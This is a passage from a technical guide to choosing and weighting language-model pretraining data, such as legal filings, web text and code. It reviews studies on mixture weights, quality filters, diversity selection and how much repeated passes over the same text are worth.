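Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate, where the overshoot hardly matters. They ranked 23 datasets with a 125-million-parameter model and again with a 1-billion-parameter model tuned for each dataset. When the small model was trained at a learning rate of 0.00001, the rank correlation between the two was above 0.95. It was much weaker at the common rate of 0.0003. They suspect that loosely deduplicated text favors lower rates. If so, a repetitive archive of legal filings could look better or worse than web text because of the learning rate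 rather than its legal content.

Neither study tests models above 1 billion parameters, and some rankings change as models grow. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 passes over a small dataset than with 24, but an 80-million-parameter model did better with 24. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best share of knowledge-rich text rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall.

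The broad pattern in the Common Pile comparison held at a larger scale. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of the Comma dataset. Like the small model, it did well on exam questions and badly on everyday ones. It scored 42.4% on MMLU, against 34.8% for the first LLaMA model of similar size and training budget, but 62.6% on HellaSwag, against 76.2%. Small trials are therefore useful for finding large differences between sources, but a gap as small as the 0.1 points between Comma and OSCAR is not meaningful.

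### Models trained mostly on legal text

*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) tests more closely what legal text can do. To see how well a model could perform without copyrighted training data, the researchers trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters on text with few or no restrictions. The first used only public-domain data, 86% of it legal text, mainly court decisions. The second added code and online discussions, and the third also added Wikipedia and scientific papers. The researchers compared all three with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile.

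The table gives each model's perplexity on several kinds of text, where lower is better.

| Training text | Legal share | Court documents | Wikipedia | News | Product reviews | Average of 14 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain only | 86% | 5.3 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 81.1 | 29.1 |
| With code and discussions | 27% | 5.7 | 20.3 | 23.3 | 34.8 | 17.3 |
| With Wikipedia and papers as well | 12% | 6.5 | 11.3 | 21.2 | 37.0 | 16.0 |
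| The Pile (Pythia) | 9% | 5.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 22.9 | 11.4 |

All four datasets contain between 27 and 31 billion tokens of legal text. They differ mainly in how much other text they include, so comparing them shows the effect of adding other subjects to a roughly constant amount of legal text. The model trained mostly on legal text had a loss per token only 0.055 lower than Pythia's on court documents, but 1.16 higher on Wikipedia, a difference about 20 times as large.

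The comparison isn't perfectly fair. The mostly legal model trained on 60 billion tokens, while the other two SILO models trained on 250 and 350 billion. Pythia also had an advantage on court documents because the Pile includes text from the same source. But the main result is still fairly convincing because the differences are large and follow subject matter. Min and colleagues found that their second model fell further behind Pythia on kinds of text whose wording overlapped less with their training data (a correlation of −0.72).

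A model may reach low perplexity on court documents through better legal reasoning or through better guesses about captions and citation formats, so low perplexity doesn't establish that the model is good at legal work. The SILO researchers tested their second model on ten classification tasks, including news topics and reviews, but none was about law. Their study is therefore evidence that legal text helps a model predict court documents, but it doesn't measure how much that text helps on legal tasks.

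The owner of an archive could test this with CaseHOLD, in which a model picks the correct holding of a cited case, or CUAD, in which it finds particular clauses in contracts. Scores on either need careful interpretation if the model was trained on the Common Pile, which includes training examples from both benchmarks.

Min and colleagues also let their second model look up passages in a separate store of text while making predictions. With a store matched to each subject, this closed about 90% of the gap to Pythia. They used the store to supply general text to a narrow model, but the owner of a legal archive might do the reverse by keeping most filings in a searchable store instead of training on them.

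### Shares set by hand

After testing each source, a developer decides how much of each to use. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on every source with more than about 7 billion tokens, again for 28 billion tokens each. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. They gave the better sources more weight and the worse ones less, and limited every source to six passes in a trillion-token run. They assumed that the smaller sources were good and gave them six passes without testing them.

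| Source | Share of the filtered text | Passes | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 36.0% | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Computer code | 14.1% | 2 | 13.0% |
| Research papers (peS2o) | 9.9% | 6 | 27.4% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 8.0% | 1 | 3.7% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 4.9% | 6 | 13.5% |
| US court decisions | 4.2% | 1 | 1.9% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3.2% | 6 | 8.7% |
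| Wikipedia and related sites | 3.1% | 6 | 8.6% |
| US Government Publishing Office | 2.0% | 0.25 | 0.2% |

The model was trained on six passes through the peS2o research papers but only a quarter of the patents, which gave a page of research 24 times the weight of a page of a patent. Patents are the closest thing in this collection to a giant archive of filings because they are numerous, formal and repetitive. Before mixing the sources, Kandpal and colleagues had expected the patents' wording to be a problem. Court decisions were cut less than patents but still ended up with less than half their natural share.

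It is hard to say how much these weights helped, because the published dataset comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same sources in their natural proportions. The benchmarks also influenced the choice of weights, so weights chosen for legal drafting might be quite different.

A further experiment suggests that a high share of patents does little harm if it comes early in training. Kandpal and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens in three equal stages. In the first stage, patents made up 67% of the text and books from before 1929 made up 19%. The second stage used the normal mixture, and the third favored the best sources and those most relevant to the benchmarks. Patents made up at least 24% of the whole run, about six times their usual share.

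The three-stage run averaged 53.5 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 53.6 for the main run. A better comparison is a run that used the same batch size as the three-stage run and scored 53.8. Both differences are small, but the third stage may have made up for losses in the first, and there was only one run of each kind. The experiment therefore doesn't show that patents are as useful as the text they displaced. Still, it gives a developer with too many filings a reason to try them early in training and keep the most useful text for the end.

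### Shares set by a formula

Choosing weights by hand gets harder as the number of sources grows, so researchers have tried to automate it. DoReMi (2023), now mostly of historical interest, trains a small model and adjusts each source's weight during training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes DoReMi's aim as minimizing the largest excess loss (the gap to a reference model) on any source. Sources where the small model is far behind get more weight, and the final shares are the average weights over the run. A small model would probably catch up quickly on filings full of templates, which would then get little weight. The weights can swing widely when the model trains on each text only once, so they may not settle until it has used a large part of the collection.

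RegMix instead trains many small models on different random mixtures and fits a formula that predicts the result from each source's share. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), RegMix's main experiment used 512 models, each trained on a billion tokens from 17 parts of the Pile. The method assumes that a mixture that is relatively good for a small model will also be relatively good for a large one.

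Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, worked out how to make this approach practical while preparing the training data for Olmo 3. They checked how well small models predicted the ranking of mixtures for models with 1 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters and above 0.89 for those with 15 million or more. RegMix describes its small models as having 1 million parameters, but Chen and colleagues found from the public code that they had closer to 15 million.

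Their own procedure has three steps:

1. Train at least 3(m + 1) small models on different mixtures, where m is the number of sources. With 24 sources that means 75 models.
2. For each task, fit a formula that predicts the model's error from the shares p₁ to pₘ: error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ). A negative value of a for one source means that a larger share of it lowers the error.
3. Find the shares with the lowest average predicted error, subject to a limit on repetition.

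The limit on repetition is

pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R

where Nⱼ is the number of tokens in source j, R is the number of tokens in the final training run, and k is the largest number of passes the developer will accept. If code is 5% of the available text and the formula asks for a mixture with 40% code, a run as long as the whole collection would read the code eight times. The limit rules this out in advance.

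Chen and colleagues also found that the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in practice. The formula has errors, and an exact search tends to pick mixtures whose scores it overestimates. They got better results by adding a penalty for moving too far from the natural proportions. The penalty is sensible for ordinary web topics, but it may not suit an archive's owner, because if filings are 90% of the available text, it pulls their share back toward 90%.

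Random mixtures near the natural proportions cause a similar problem. If every small model trains on between 85% and 95% filings, we learn almost nothing about a mixture with 5%. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, avoid this by testing extreme mixtures. They put the sources in a random order and work down the list, giving each source its maximum share until the mixture is full. They then train a second model on a mixture made from the same list in reverse. Nearly every source is either at its maximum or absent, which makes its effect easier to see.

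A linear formula is enough to analyse the results. It gives each source one number for how much it helps or hurts compared with the average source, and the final mixture includes as much of the most helpful sources as their limits allow. When the researchers divided a web collection into 288 kinds of page, models trained on this method's mixtures were 11% more accurate on average than models trained on mixtures from the best competing method.

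The mixture this method produces depends on the chosen target. With HellaSwag as the target, the method gave the maximum share to pages about health, home and hobbies, food, and adult content, which would be a poor mixture for a legal assistant. If the target includes no legal tasks or held-out filings, the method may exclude filings entirely.

Other researchers let the shares change during training. *RegMix-D* (2026) uses the progress of the small models, as well as their final results, to predict which mixture would help most at each stage. With 128 small models it did better than RegMix with 512.

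### Why MixMin did not beat the hand-set weights

MixMin needs even fewer models, only one for each source. Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, start from the observation that the best possible predictor for a mixture of texts is a weighted average of the best predictors for each source. They train a small model on each source, combine the models' predictions, and look for the weights λ that best predict a sample of target text:

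minimise the average of −ln(λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λₘfₘ)

Here fᵢ is the probability that the model trained on source i gives to a piece of the target text. The developer then uses the weights as the sources' shares in the final training run.

In an invented example, the target is 100 one-word answers. A model trained on filings assigns a probability of 0.8 to 25 of them and 0.2 to the other 75. A model trained on mixed text assigns 0.2 to the same 25 and 0.8 to the rest. When the two models' probabilities are averaged, the best weight for the filings model is 8.3%. This is well below the 25% of answers that it predicts better, because the mixed-text model also assigns those answers some probability.

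Thudi and colleagues tested MixMin on the seven sources of SlimPajama, a web-based collection. Their mixtures lowered loss by 1% to 5% on four targets, and finding them took about 0.15% of the final run's compute. Kandpal and colleagues tried MixMin on the Common Pile and found no improvement over their own weights, but they don't explain why.

A likely reason is that MixMin's formula ignores how much text each source has. The SlimPajama test used up to 3.2 billion tokens from each source and final runs of 3.2 or 8.2 billion, so the model would have made fewer than three passes over even a source with all the weight. The Common Pile's sources range from a few million tokens to 165 billion. If MixMin had given 10% of a trillion-token run to the LibreTexts textbooks, which have 0.9 billion tokens, the model would have trained on them 111 times. The hand-set weights had a limit of six passes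 from the start. They also drew on information similar to what MixMin uses, because Kandpal and colleagues had already trained a model on each large source and tested it on benchmarks, so an automatic method had less to add.

### An archive nine times larger than everything else

Suppose a developer has 900 billion tokens of filings, 100 billion tokens of text on other subjects, and enough compute to train on 200 billion tokens. The simplest option is to sample each source in proportion to its size. Another is to limit filings to 5% of the training tokens.

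| | In proportion to size | Filings capped at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Filings read | 180 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| Part of the archive used | 20% | 1.1% |
| Mixed text read | 20 billion tokens | 190 billion tokens |
| Passes over the mixed text | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Different tokens read | 200 billion | 110 billion |

Under proportional sampling, the model trains on 180 billion tokens of filings but only a fifth of the mixed text. With the cap, it trains on all the mixed text nearly twice, and a second pass is usually almost as useful as new text. The capped run uses fewer unique tokens overall but five times as much unique text on other subjects.

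The cap of 10 billion tokens still leaves room for 5 million filings at 2,000 tokens each. Because the developer needs only one filing in 90, it can deduplicate strictly and select carefully and still have enough. The archive's size is useful mainly because it gives the developer more filings to choose from.

The SILO results give a rough idea of what to expect. Legal text made up 86% of the training data for SILO's mostly legal model and 9% for Pythia. Pythia was slightly worse at predicting court documents and far better at predicting nearly everything else. The capped mixture is very probably the better choice for a general-purpose model, but the right share could be much higher than 5% for a model that only has to draft motions.

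The cap also depends on the budget, because a longer run soon repeats the 100 billion tokens of mixed text too often. The last column applies the limit from *Olmix*, with a maximum of four passes over the mixed text.

| Training tokens | Passes over mixed text with filings at 5% | Smallest possible share of filings with at most four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1.9 | 0% |
| 400 billion | 3.8 | 0% |
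| 1 trillion | 9.5 | 60% |
| 2 trillion | 19 | 80% |

At a trillion tokens, the developer has to accept more repetition, use far more filings, find other text or stop training earlier. Each option has a drawback, so a share that worked for a short run may not suit a long one.

The 5% share is arbitrary, and the developer can test others with little compute. For two sources, the rule in *Olmix* calls for nine small models. If each has 30 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens, all nine together need about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is 0.05% of the compute for training a model of 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The nine mixtures should range from 0% to 100% filings.

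Such a test may still overstate how useful filings are, because a model with 30 million parameters is probably still learning standard legal phrases after 3 billion tokens. Repeating the test at two or three model sizes would show whether the best share of filings falls as the model grows. Treating opinions, briefs, contracts and dockets as separate sources would also help, because setting a single share for all filings would treat a reasoned opinion and a list of docket entries as equally useful.

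## Keeping varied subjects when filtering

A developer who carefully sets the share of each source can still upset that balance by applying one quality threshold to everything. Quality classifiers score some subjects and kinds of document higher than others, so filtering for quality also changes the mix of subjects.

### How one threshold narrows a collection

The change grows as the filter becomes stricter. In an invented example, the scores of general web pages and court filings follow bell curves of the same width, but filings score one standard deviation lower on average.

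| Web pages kept | Filings kept | A web page's chance of passing, relative to a filing's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 3 times |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9 times |
| 1% | 0.04% | 23 times |

The two averages are equally far apart in every row, but the share of filings above the threshold shrinks faster than the share of web pages. At the strictest setting, an archive of 10 million filings would shrink to about 4,400. The filings may have a lower average for reasons other than bad writing. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, gives higher scores to text suited to school teaching.

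The rejected filings also contain legal knowledge that may not appear elsewhere. An encyclopedia can explain what a motion to exclude evidence is, but it rarely shows a lawyer arguing one from the facts of a particular case.

Real filters differ greatly in how much they narrow a collection's range of subjects. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 million documents from each of several web collections into 26 broad subjects. They measured the spread across subjects as an entropy, which the table also shows as an effective number of subjects.

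| Collection | Entropy in bits | Effective number of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.44 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.38 | 20.8 |
| DCLM | 4.31 | 19.8 |
| CuraWeb | 4.30 | 19.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 4.09 | 17.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.73 | 13.3 |

All the collections below the first row are filtered. DCLM's collection is spread across subjects almost as evenly as Common Crawl, while FineWeb-Edu's three largest subjects make up 48.2% of its documents. Li and colleagues say this concentration reduces its coverage of law, business and entertainment. But the measure uses only 26 subjects, so it can miss losses within each one. For example, a collection's share of legal text could stay the same even if a law firm's blog posts replaced every brief.

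### Early warnings about strict filters

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that a stricter filter does not always give better training data. He trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on web text filtered at six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Every model had 40 GB of training text, so the fall was not due to a smaller amount of data.

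Gao's classifier distinguished web pages shared on Reddit from ordinary ones. To see what it was removing, he trained a second classifier to recognise text that resembled books. The share of such text stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling biomedical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Gao explains the fall in accuracy by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A strict filter increasingly selects pages for superficial features that the classifier scores highly.

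His results come from one classifier, and the best threshold varied by task. DCLM's later classifier worked best when it kept only 10% of documents, so how much filtering is harmful depends on the classifier. Newer classifiers can still remove whole kinds of text.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality* (2022) examines whose writing the filters reject by scoring articles from US high-school newspapers with a reconstruction of the filter for GPT-3, an early large language model. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. *AboutMe* (2024) extends the question to millions of websites whose creators describe themselves, and reports that some quality classifiers act much like subject filters. Two of the filters slightly increased the share of websites about law, from 1.4% to 1.5%.

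That last result is only mildly reassuring for an archive of filings. A lawyer's website is usually polished prose written for the public, but a court archive also contains forms, dockets and letters from people without lawyers. A filter would probably remove the letters most often, because their format is unusual and their writing is informal.

### Quotas for subjects and formats

A filter can improve a model by choosing better pages on each subject or by choosing more useful subjects. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Organize the Web*. They sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They then copied the proportions of topics and formats that a quality filter would have produced, without using the filter to choose individual pages.

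Copying only the proportions of subjects and formats that FineWeb-Edu's filter selects kept up to 84% of the filter's improvement. Much of its benefit therefore came from favoring certain subjects and formats, rather than from picking better individual pages. Copying DCLM's proportions worked much less well, so its classifier seems to gain more from its choice of individual pages.

Wettig and colleagues also combined quotas with filtering. They decided how many tokens to take from each combination of topic and format, then took the highest-scoring pages from each. They ranked a page on home repairs against other pages on home repairs instead of against science lessons. They tested the results by training 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens.

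| Selection | Average of nine tests | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | 30.3 | 57.5 |
| Quotas only | 54.6 | 32.7 | 60.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu, one threshold | 54.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu with quotas | 56.2 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| DCLM, one threshold | 55.1 | 33.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM with quotas | 56.1 | 33.8 | 63.1 |

Without a quality filter, quotas raised scores on exam questions (MMLU) and on completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) by about 2.5 points each. With a filter, they hardly changed MMLU but raised HellaSwag by 4 to 6.5 points, more than making up for the loss that FineWeb-Edu's filter alone had caused there. This is good evidence for varying the threshold by group, although the researchers had chosen the quotas to suit those two tests, using 512 small models for each set of groups. The other seven tests are a fairer check, and their average rose by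 1.6 points for FineWeb-Edu and 0.7 for DCLM.

The experiment supports quotas designed for particular uses, but it doesn't show that every subject should keep its natural share. Someone building a legal assistant would need to include legal tasks among the targets when choosing quotas.

### Leverage scores

Quotas work only for groups that someone has thought to define. A developer can instead score each document by how much it differs from the documents already chosen. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* does this with leverage scores, a tool from statistics.

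The method turns each document into an embedding of length 1. If X is the table of embeddings for the n documents already chosen, the leverage score of a candidate z is

ℓ(z) = zᵀ(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹z

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula is easier to read when rewritten as a sum over independent directions in the space of embeddings:

ℓ(z) = Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

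Here zᵢ² is the share of the candidate that lies along direction i, and σᵢ² is the corresponding share for the documents already chosen. A candidate scores highly if it lies mostly along directions that are rare among those documents. Geometrically, the score measures how much the candidate would expand the volume the chosen documents span.

Suppose the chosen filings lie along three directions: 75% corporate disclosure, 24% contracts and 1% housing disputes. Ignoring λ, another disclosure scores 1/0.75, or about 1.3. A contract scores 4.2 and a housing complaint scores 100. If housing disputes later reach 10% of the selection, the next one scores only 10. The method therefore stops favoring a subject once the selection contains enough of it.

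To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers processed documents in batches of 1,024, updating the table as they chose more. This took about 3 hours for a set of web pages, compared with 217 hours for an earlier diversity method. They then trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. In the table below, loss on code is in bits per byte, and lower is better. The runs with added code used 70% web text and 30% code.

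| Web pages | Added code | Loss on code | Average of seven language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 2.73 | 47.7 |
| Top 40% by DCLM score | None | 2.67 | 50.2 |
| Top 40% by leverage | None | 2.56 | 48.9 |
| Top 40% by DCLM score | Random | 0.663 | 50.5 |
| Top 40% by DCLM score | Top 50% by leverage | 0.637 | 51.5 |
| Top 40% by leverage | Top 50% by leverage | 0.625 | 49.9 |

Combining web pages filtered for quality with code chosen for diversity gave the best language results of any mixture and nearly the best code results. But a small change in the cutoff weakened this advantage. When the researchers kept the top 40% of the code instead of the top 50%, the combination scored 0.650 on code and 50.1 on the language tests.

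DCLM's classifier kept about 50% more documents with code than random selection did, but fewer than leverage selection. From about 30 million web documents, the classifier's top 40% contained 1,544 documents with code, compared with 1,003 for a random 40% and 1,879 for leverage selection. The researchers conclude that the classifier retains too little code, but their counts support only the narrower claim that it retains less than leverage selection. Two other quality filters, QuRating and the one for Dolma 3, kept fewer documents with code than random selection.

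DCLM's filter did not reduce diversity on every measure. Its selection had a Vendi score of 179, compared with 168 for the random selection and 204 for leverage selection. A collection can become more varied overall and still lose a subject its owner needs, which is a reason to check important subjects by name.

Leverage selection might count garbled scans of filings as variety, because their embeddings may be unusual. The researchers also used only the first 512 tokens of each web page. With the same limit, the embedding of a long filing might miss what makes the case unusual.

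### Selecting for quality and diversity together

*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, from researchers at ByteDance and several universities, examines why selecting text for quality or diversity alone is not enough. When the researchers selected text from FineWeb by quality score, the chosen documents had embeddings more similar to one another than those in the whole collection. When they selected for diversity alone, they picked few of the best documents. They found similar documents among both good and bad pages, so removing similar documents without regard to quality discards good ones too.

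Their own method, DataMask, looks for the subset with the highest value of

λ × average quality + (1 − λ) × diversity

where λ sets the balance and diversity is the negative of the average similarity between documents. Checking every possible subset is impossible, so DataMask gives each document a probability of selection and draws many random subsets. It raises the probabilities of documents in subsets that score above average, lowers the others, and repeats the process thousands of times.

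The researchers used DataMask to choose about 1.5 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A model of about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on this selection for 400 billion tokens, averaged 48.1 on 12 tests. The same model averaged 44.9 when trained on unfiltered FineWeb, 46.8 on FineWeb-Edu and 43.8 on data from which documents with similar embeddings had been removed. About a third of the gain over unfiltered FineWeb came from one trivia test, where the score rose from 35.2 to 47.3. On HellaSwag, the model trained on DataMask's selection did worse than the one trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

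The researchers also tested a more repetitive pool of about 500 billion tokens, made from 500 of FineWeb's 10,000 clusters. A model trained on the top 20% by quality learned faster at first, but the model trained on the raw pool quickly caught up. Lack of variety is one possible reason. Another is repeated data, because the top 20% held roughly 100 billion tokens and the 400-billion-token run went through it about four times, while the other run did not complete one pass through the raw pool. The result is a reason for caution about strict filtering in long runs on a limited pool, and does not apply to all of FineWeb.

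In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared quality and diversity more directly. They measured diversity with a version of the Vendi score that compares gradients instead of embeddings, so two documents count as similar if training on them would change a small model in similar ways. They filtered each of two collections in several ways, keeping about half the text each time, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on ten tests.

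| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar embeddings | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

The combined selection was best on both collections. On DCLM, the documents it chose had a lower average quality score than those chosen by quality alone (2.95 against 3.18), so accepting somewhat weaker documents for variety did no visible harm.

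The FineWeb averages depend heavily on one test, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the quality-only model scored 49.5, against 64.1 for the random selection. Without that test, quality alone beats random selection by about a point, and the lead of the combined selection over quality alone shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.6. A benefit from combining quality and diversity is plausible, especially since DataMask's results also support it, but the size of that benefit is uncertain.

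Removing documents just because their embeddings were similar looks like a poor substitute. It lowered the average by 1.1 points on FineWeb in both studies and made no difference on DCLM.

### CuraWeb's gentler filters

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, built CuraWeb to protect specialized subjects at every stage of preparation. They removed exact copies and blocked spam and adult sites, which left 39.1 billion web documents. Standard rules for web text would have kept only 12.7 billion of these. Such rules often reject pages with many symbols, which may be mathematics. The researchers dropped or loosened the rules that made these mistakes, and exempted pages about mathematics, science and code from them. This kept 34.2 billion documents. They then used a model to score writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and cut the number to 23.3 billion.

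Deduplication removed far more documents. MinHash reduced the 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and comparing embeddings then reduced them to 6.4 billion. The second step caught groups of pages that shared a structure but differed in details, such as salary calculators for each US state. Debt-collection complaints also share a structure and differ in details.

Because specialized documents share a lot of vocabulary, the researchers required more than one close match before deleting a document. Each match adds points, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 to 8 for one of at least 0.99, and the software deletes a document only when its total reaches 10. A language model judged that 37.5% of pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99 were not duplicates. The points system lowered the error rate to 28%, which is still high for an archive where two nearly identical motions may differ in the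 fact that decides the case.

Finally, the researchers sampled 2 trillion tokens using a score weighted 60% on the value of the content and 40% on diversity. Across ten tests, 3-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens averaged 48.1 with CuraWeb, 46.3 with DCLM and 44.3 with FineWeb-Edu. At a trillion training tokens, CuraWeb still led DCLM by about two points.

Broader coverage of subjects probably does not explain that lead, since DCLM's documents are spread slightly more evenly over the 26 subjects. Nearly 90% of the advantage at 200 billion tokens came from MMLU, a harder version of it, and a set of arithmetic problems. The researchers' preference for text with knowledge and reasoning may matter more. Models also did worse without the second round of deduplication, or when the researchers sampled uniformly instead of using their scores.

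### A procedure for legal filings

None of these studies measured how many court filings a general filter rejects. The owner of an archive can find out by filtering a sample and then protect the groups that lose most:

1. Label each document by subject and format.
2. Compare each group's share of tokens before and after filtering.
3. Set a threshold or quota within each group that the model needs.
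4. Train small models on the old and new selections, and test them on tasks from the groups that shrank.

General subject labels are too broad for the first step, since almost the whole archive would fall under "Law and Government", one of CuraWeb's 26 subjects. Labels for area of law, such as housing, bankruptcy and patents, and for format, such as opinions, briefs, dockets and letters, would be more useful. Court records already contain some of this information. For the rest, the owner could follow Wettig and colleagues, who had large language models label a sample and then trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to label everything else.

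Automatic clustering takes less work but would probably miss differences in format. When Wettig and colleagues grouped web pages by embeddings, the groups matched topics much more closely than formats (0.46 against 0.13, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Clusters of filings might therefore mix patent opinions with patent dockets.

An invented archive of 10 million filings illustrates the second and third steps. In it, a single threshold accepts 30% of opinions, 8% of briefs and 0.1% of letters from people without lawyers.

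| Group | In the archive | Kept with one threshold | Kept with the top 10% of each group | Kept with a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 2 million | 600,000 | 200,000 | 520,000 |
| Briefs | 5 million | 400,000 | 500,000 | 420,000 |
| Letters | 3 million | 3,000 | 300,000 | 62,000 |

All three methods keep about a million documents. A single threshold nearly eliminates the letters. Taking the top tenth of each group restores them but drops 400,000 opinions that passed the single threshold. The compromise moves the number kept from each group a fifth of the way from the first result to the second. It keeps 20 times as many letters as the single threshold and loses only 80,000 opinions. The right balance depends on the model's purpose. A tool that helps tenants write to a court needs more letters than a tool that summarises appeals.

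The table counts documents for simplicity, but the quotas should count tokens, since one brief may be as long as twenty letters.

Quotas let in some weaker text, and the owner can limit the damage by setting a minimum standard for every group. The ByteDance researchers found that selecting for diversity sometimes brought in extremely poor documents. In one test, removing the worst 40–50% of documents before selection raised the average score from 44.3 to 45.0. For filings, the minimum standard should be legibility and completeness, because requiring polished prose would exclude the letters again.

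Small groups are also vulnerable to labelling errors. If a classifier mistakes 1% of the 5 million briefs for letters, 50,000 briefs enter the letters group. They would probably score higher than the real letters and could take most of a 62,000-letter quota. Someone should therefore read a sample of what each quota selects, especially for rare groups.

The fourth step needs tests on the kinds of documents the filter removed. A small model could identify what the writer of a letter wants the court to do, or predict whether the judge in a housing case granted a tenant's request. If raising the quota improves neither performance on these tasks nor the loss on held-out documents of the same kind, the owner has little reason to keep the increase.

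Filtering the web and filtering the archive also pose different risks. In the leverage-score study, adding a separate supply of code cut the loss on code from 2.67 to 0.66, even when the researchers picked the code at random. With that code included, the choice of web pages changed the loss by no more than 0.02. By analogy, a web filter that rejects legal pages probably does limited harm if the developer adds filings as a separate source. Running the same filter over the archive could remove the filings that would have made up for the rejected pages.

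### Diversity in fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of instructions with suitable answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied diversity at this stage in *From Macro to Micro*. They used six strategies to build more and less diverse sets of equal size, such as 10,000 examples, from a pool of 117,000. Some strategies varied the overall meaning of the instructions, some varied smaller units within them, and others varied the answers.

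Models generally improved as the instructions became more diverse. Performance was more strongly linked to the variety of tokens in the answers, and the sets with the most varied answers gave the best results. The 2025 version of *From Macro to Micro* defines the lowest and highest diversity that each strategy can reach as 0% and 100%, so 100% for one strategy may represent a different amount of diversity from 100% for another.

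These findings do not carry over directly to pretraining. Fine-tuning examples are usually clean, and the model already has most of its knowledge, so a more varied set mainly shows it more kinds of request and response. In a raw archive, the documents with the most unusual tokens may be broken scans or lists of docket numbers. Someone who turns filings into 10,000 fine-tuning examples should draw them from more than one type of motion, and should replace names and case numbers with placeholders before measuring how varied the answers are.

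## Repeating good text or adding weaker text

A strict filter leaves less text to train on, and a long training run may use all of it. The developer can then train on the good text again, or lower the threshold and add text that the filter had rejected. Suppose a filter keeps the best 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token archive, and the developer wants 40 billion tokens of filings in the training run. The developer can make four passes over the best 10 billion tokens or one pass over the best 40 billion. The better choice depends on how fast repeated text loses its value and on how much less the model learns from the rejected text.

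### The value of repeated passes

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over web text. They fitted a formula for D′, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at 15.39. For four passes, R is 3, and the formula gives 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)), or 3.73 passes' worth of new text. For 40 passes, R is 39 and the result is 15.2.

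| Passes over the same text | Worth in passes over new text | Worth of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

Training on the same text for a few passes gives only slightly higher loss than training on a similar amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters finished with only 0.5% higher loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

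In the example above, four passes over the best 10 billion tokens are worth about 37 billion tokens of new text of the same quality. Adding 30 billion weaker tokens instead of repeating the good ones would be better only if each was worth at least 91% as much as a good one. With a budget of 400 billion tokens, that threshold falls to 34%. Forty passes over the best tenth of the archive are worth 152 billion tokens of new text, and four passes over the whole archive would beat that if a weaker token was worth at least 34% of a good one. Both calculations make the simplifying assumption that a weaker token is worth the same fraction of a good one for models of any size.

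The figure for 40 passes is probably too generous. In the formula, extra passes can become worthless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues also excluded from their fit the runs they had identified as getting worse with more passes or parameters. They warn that the formula significantly underestimates the loss of failing models, such as those they trained for 44 passes.

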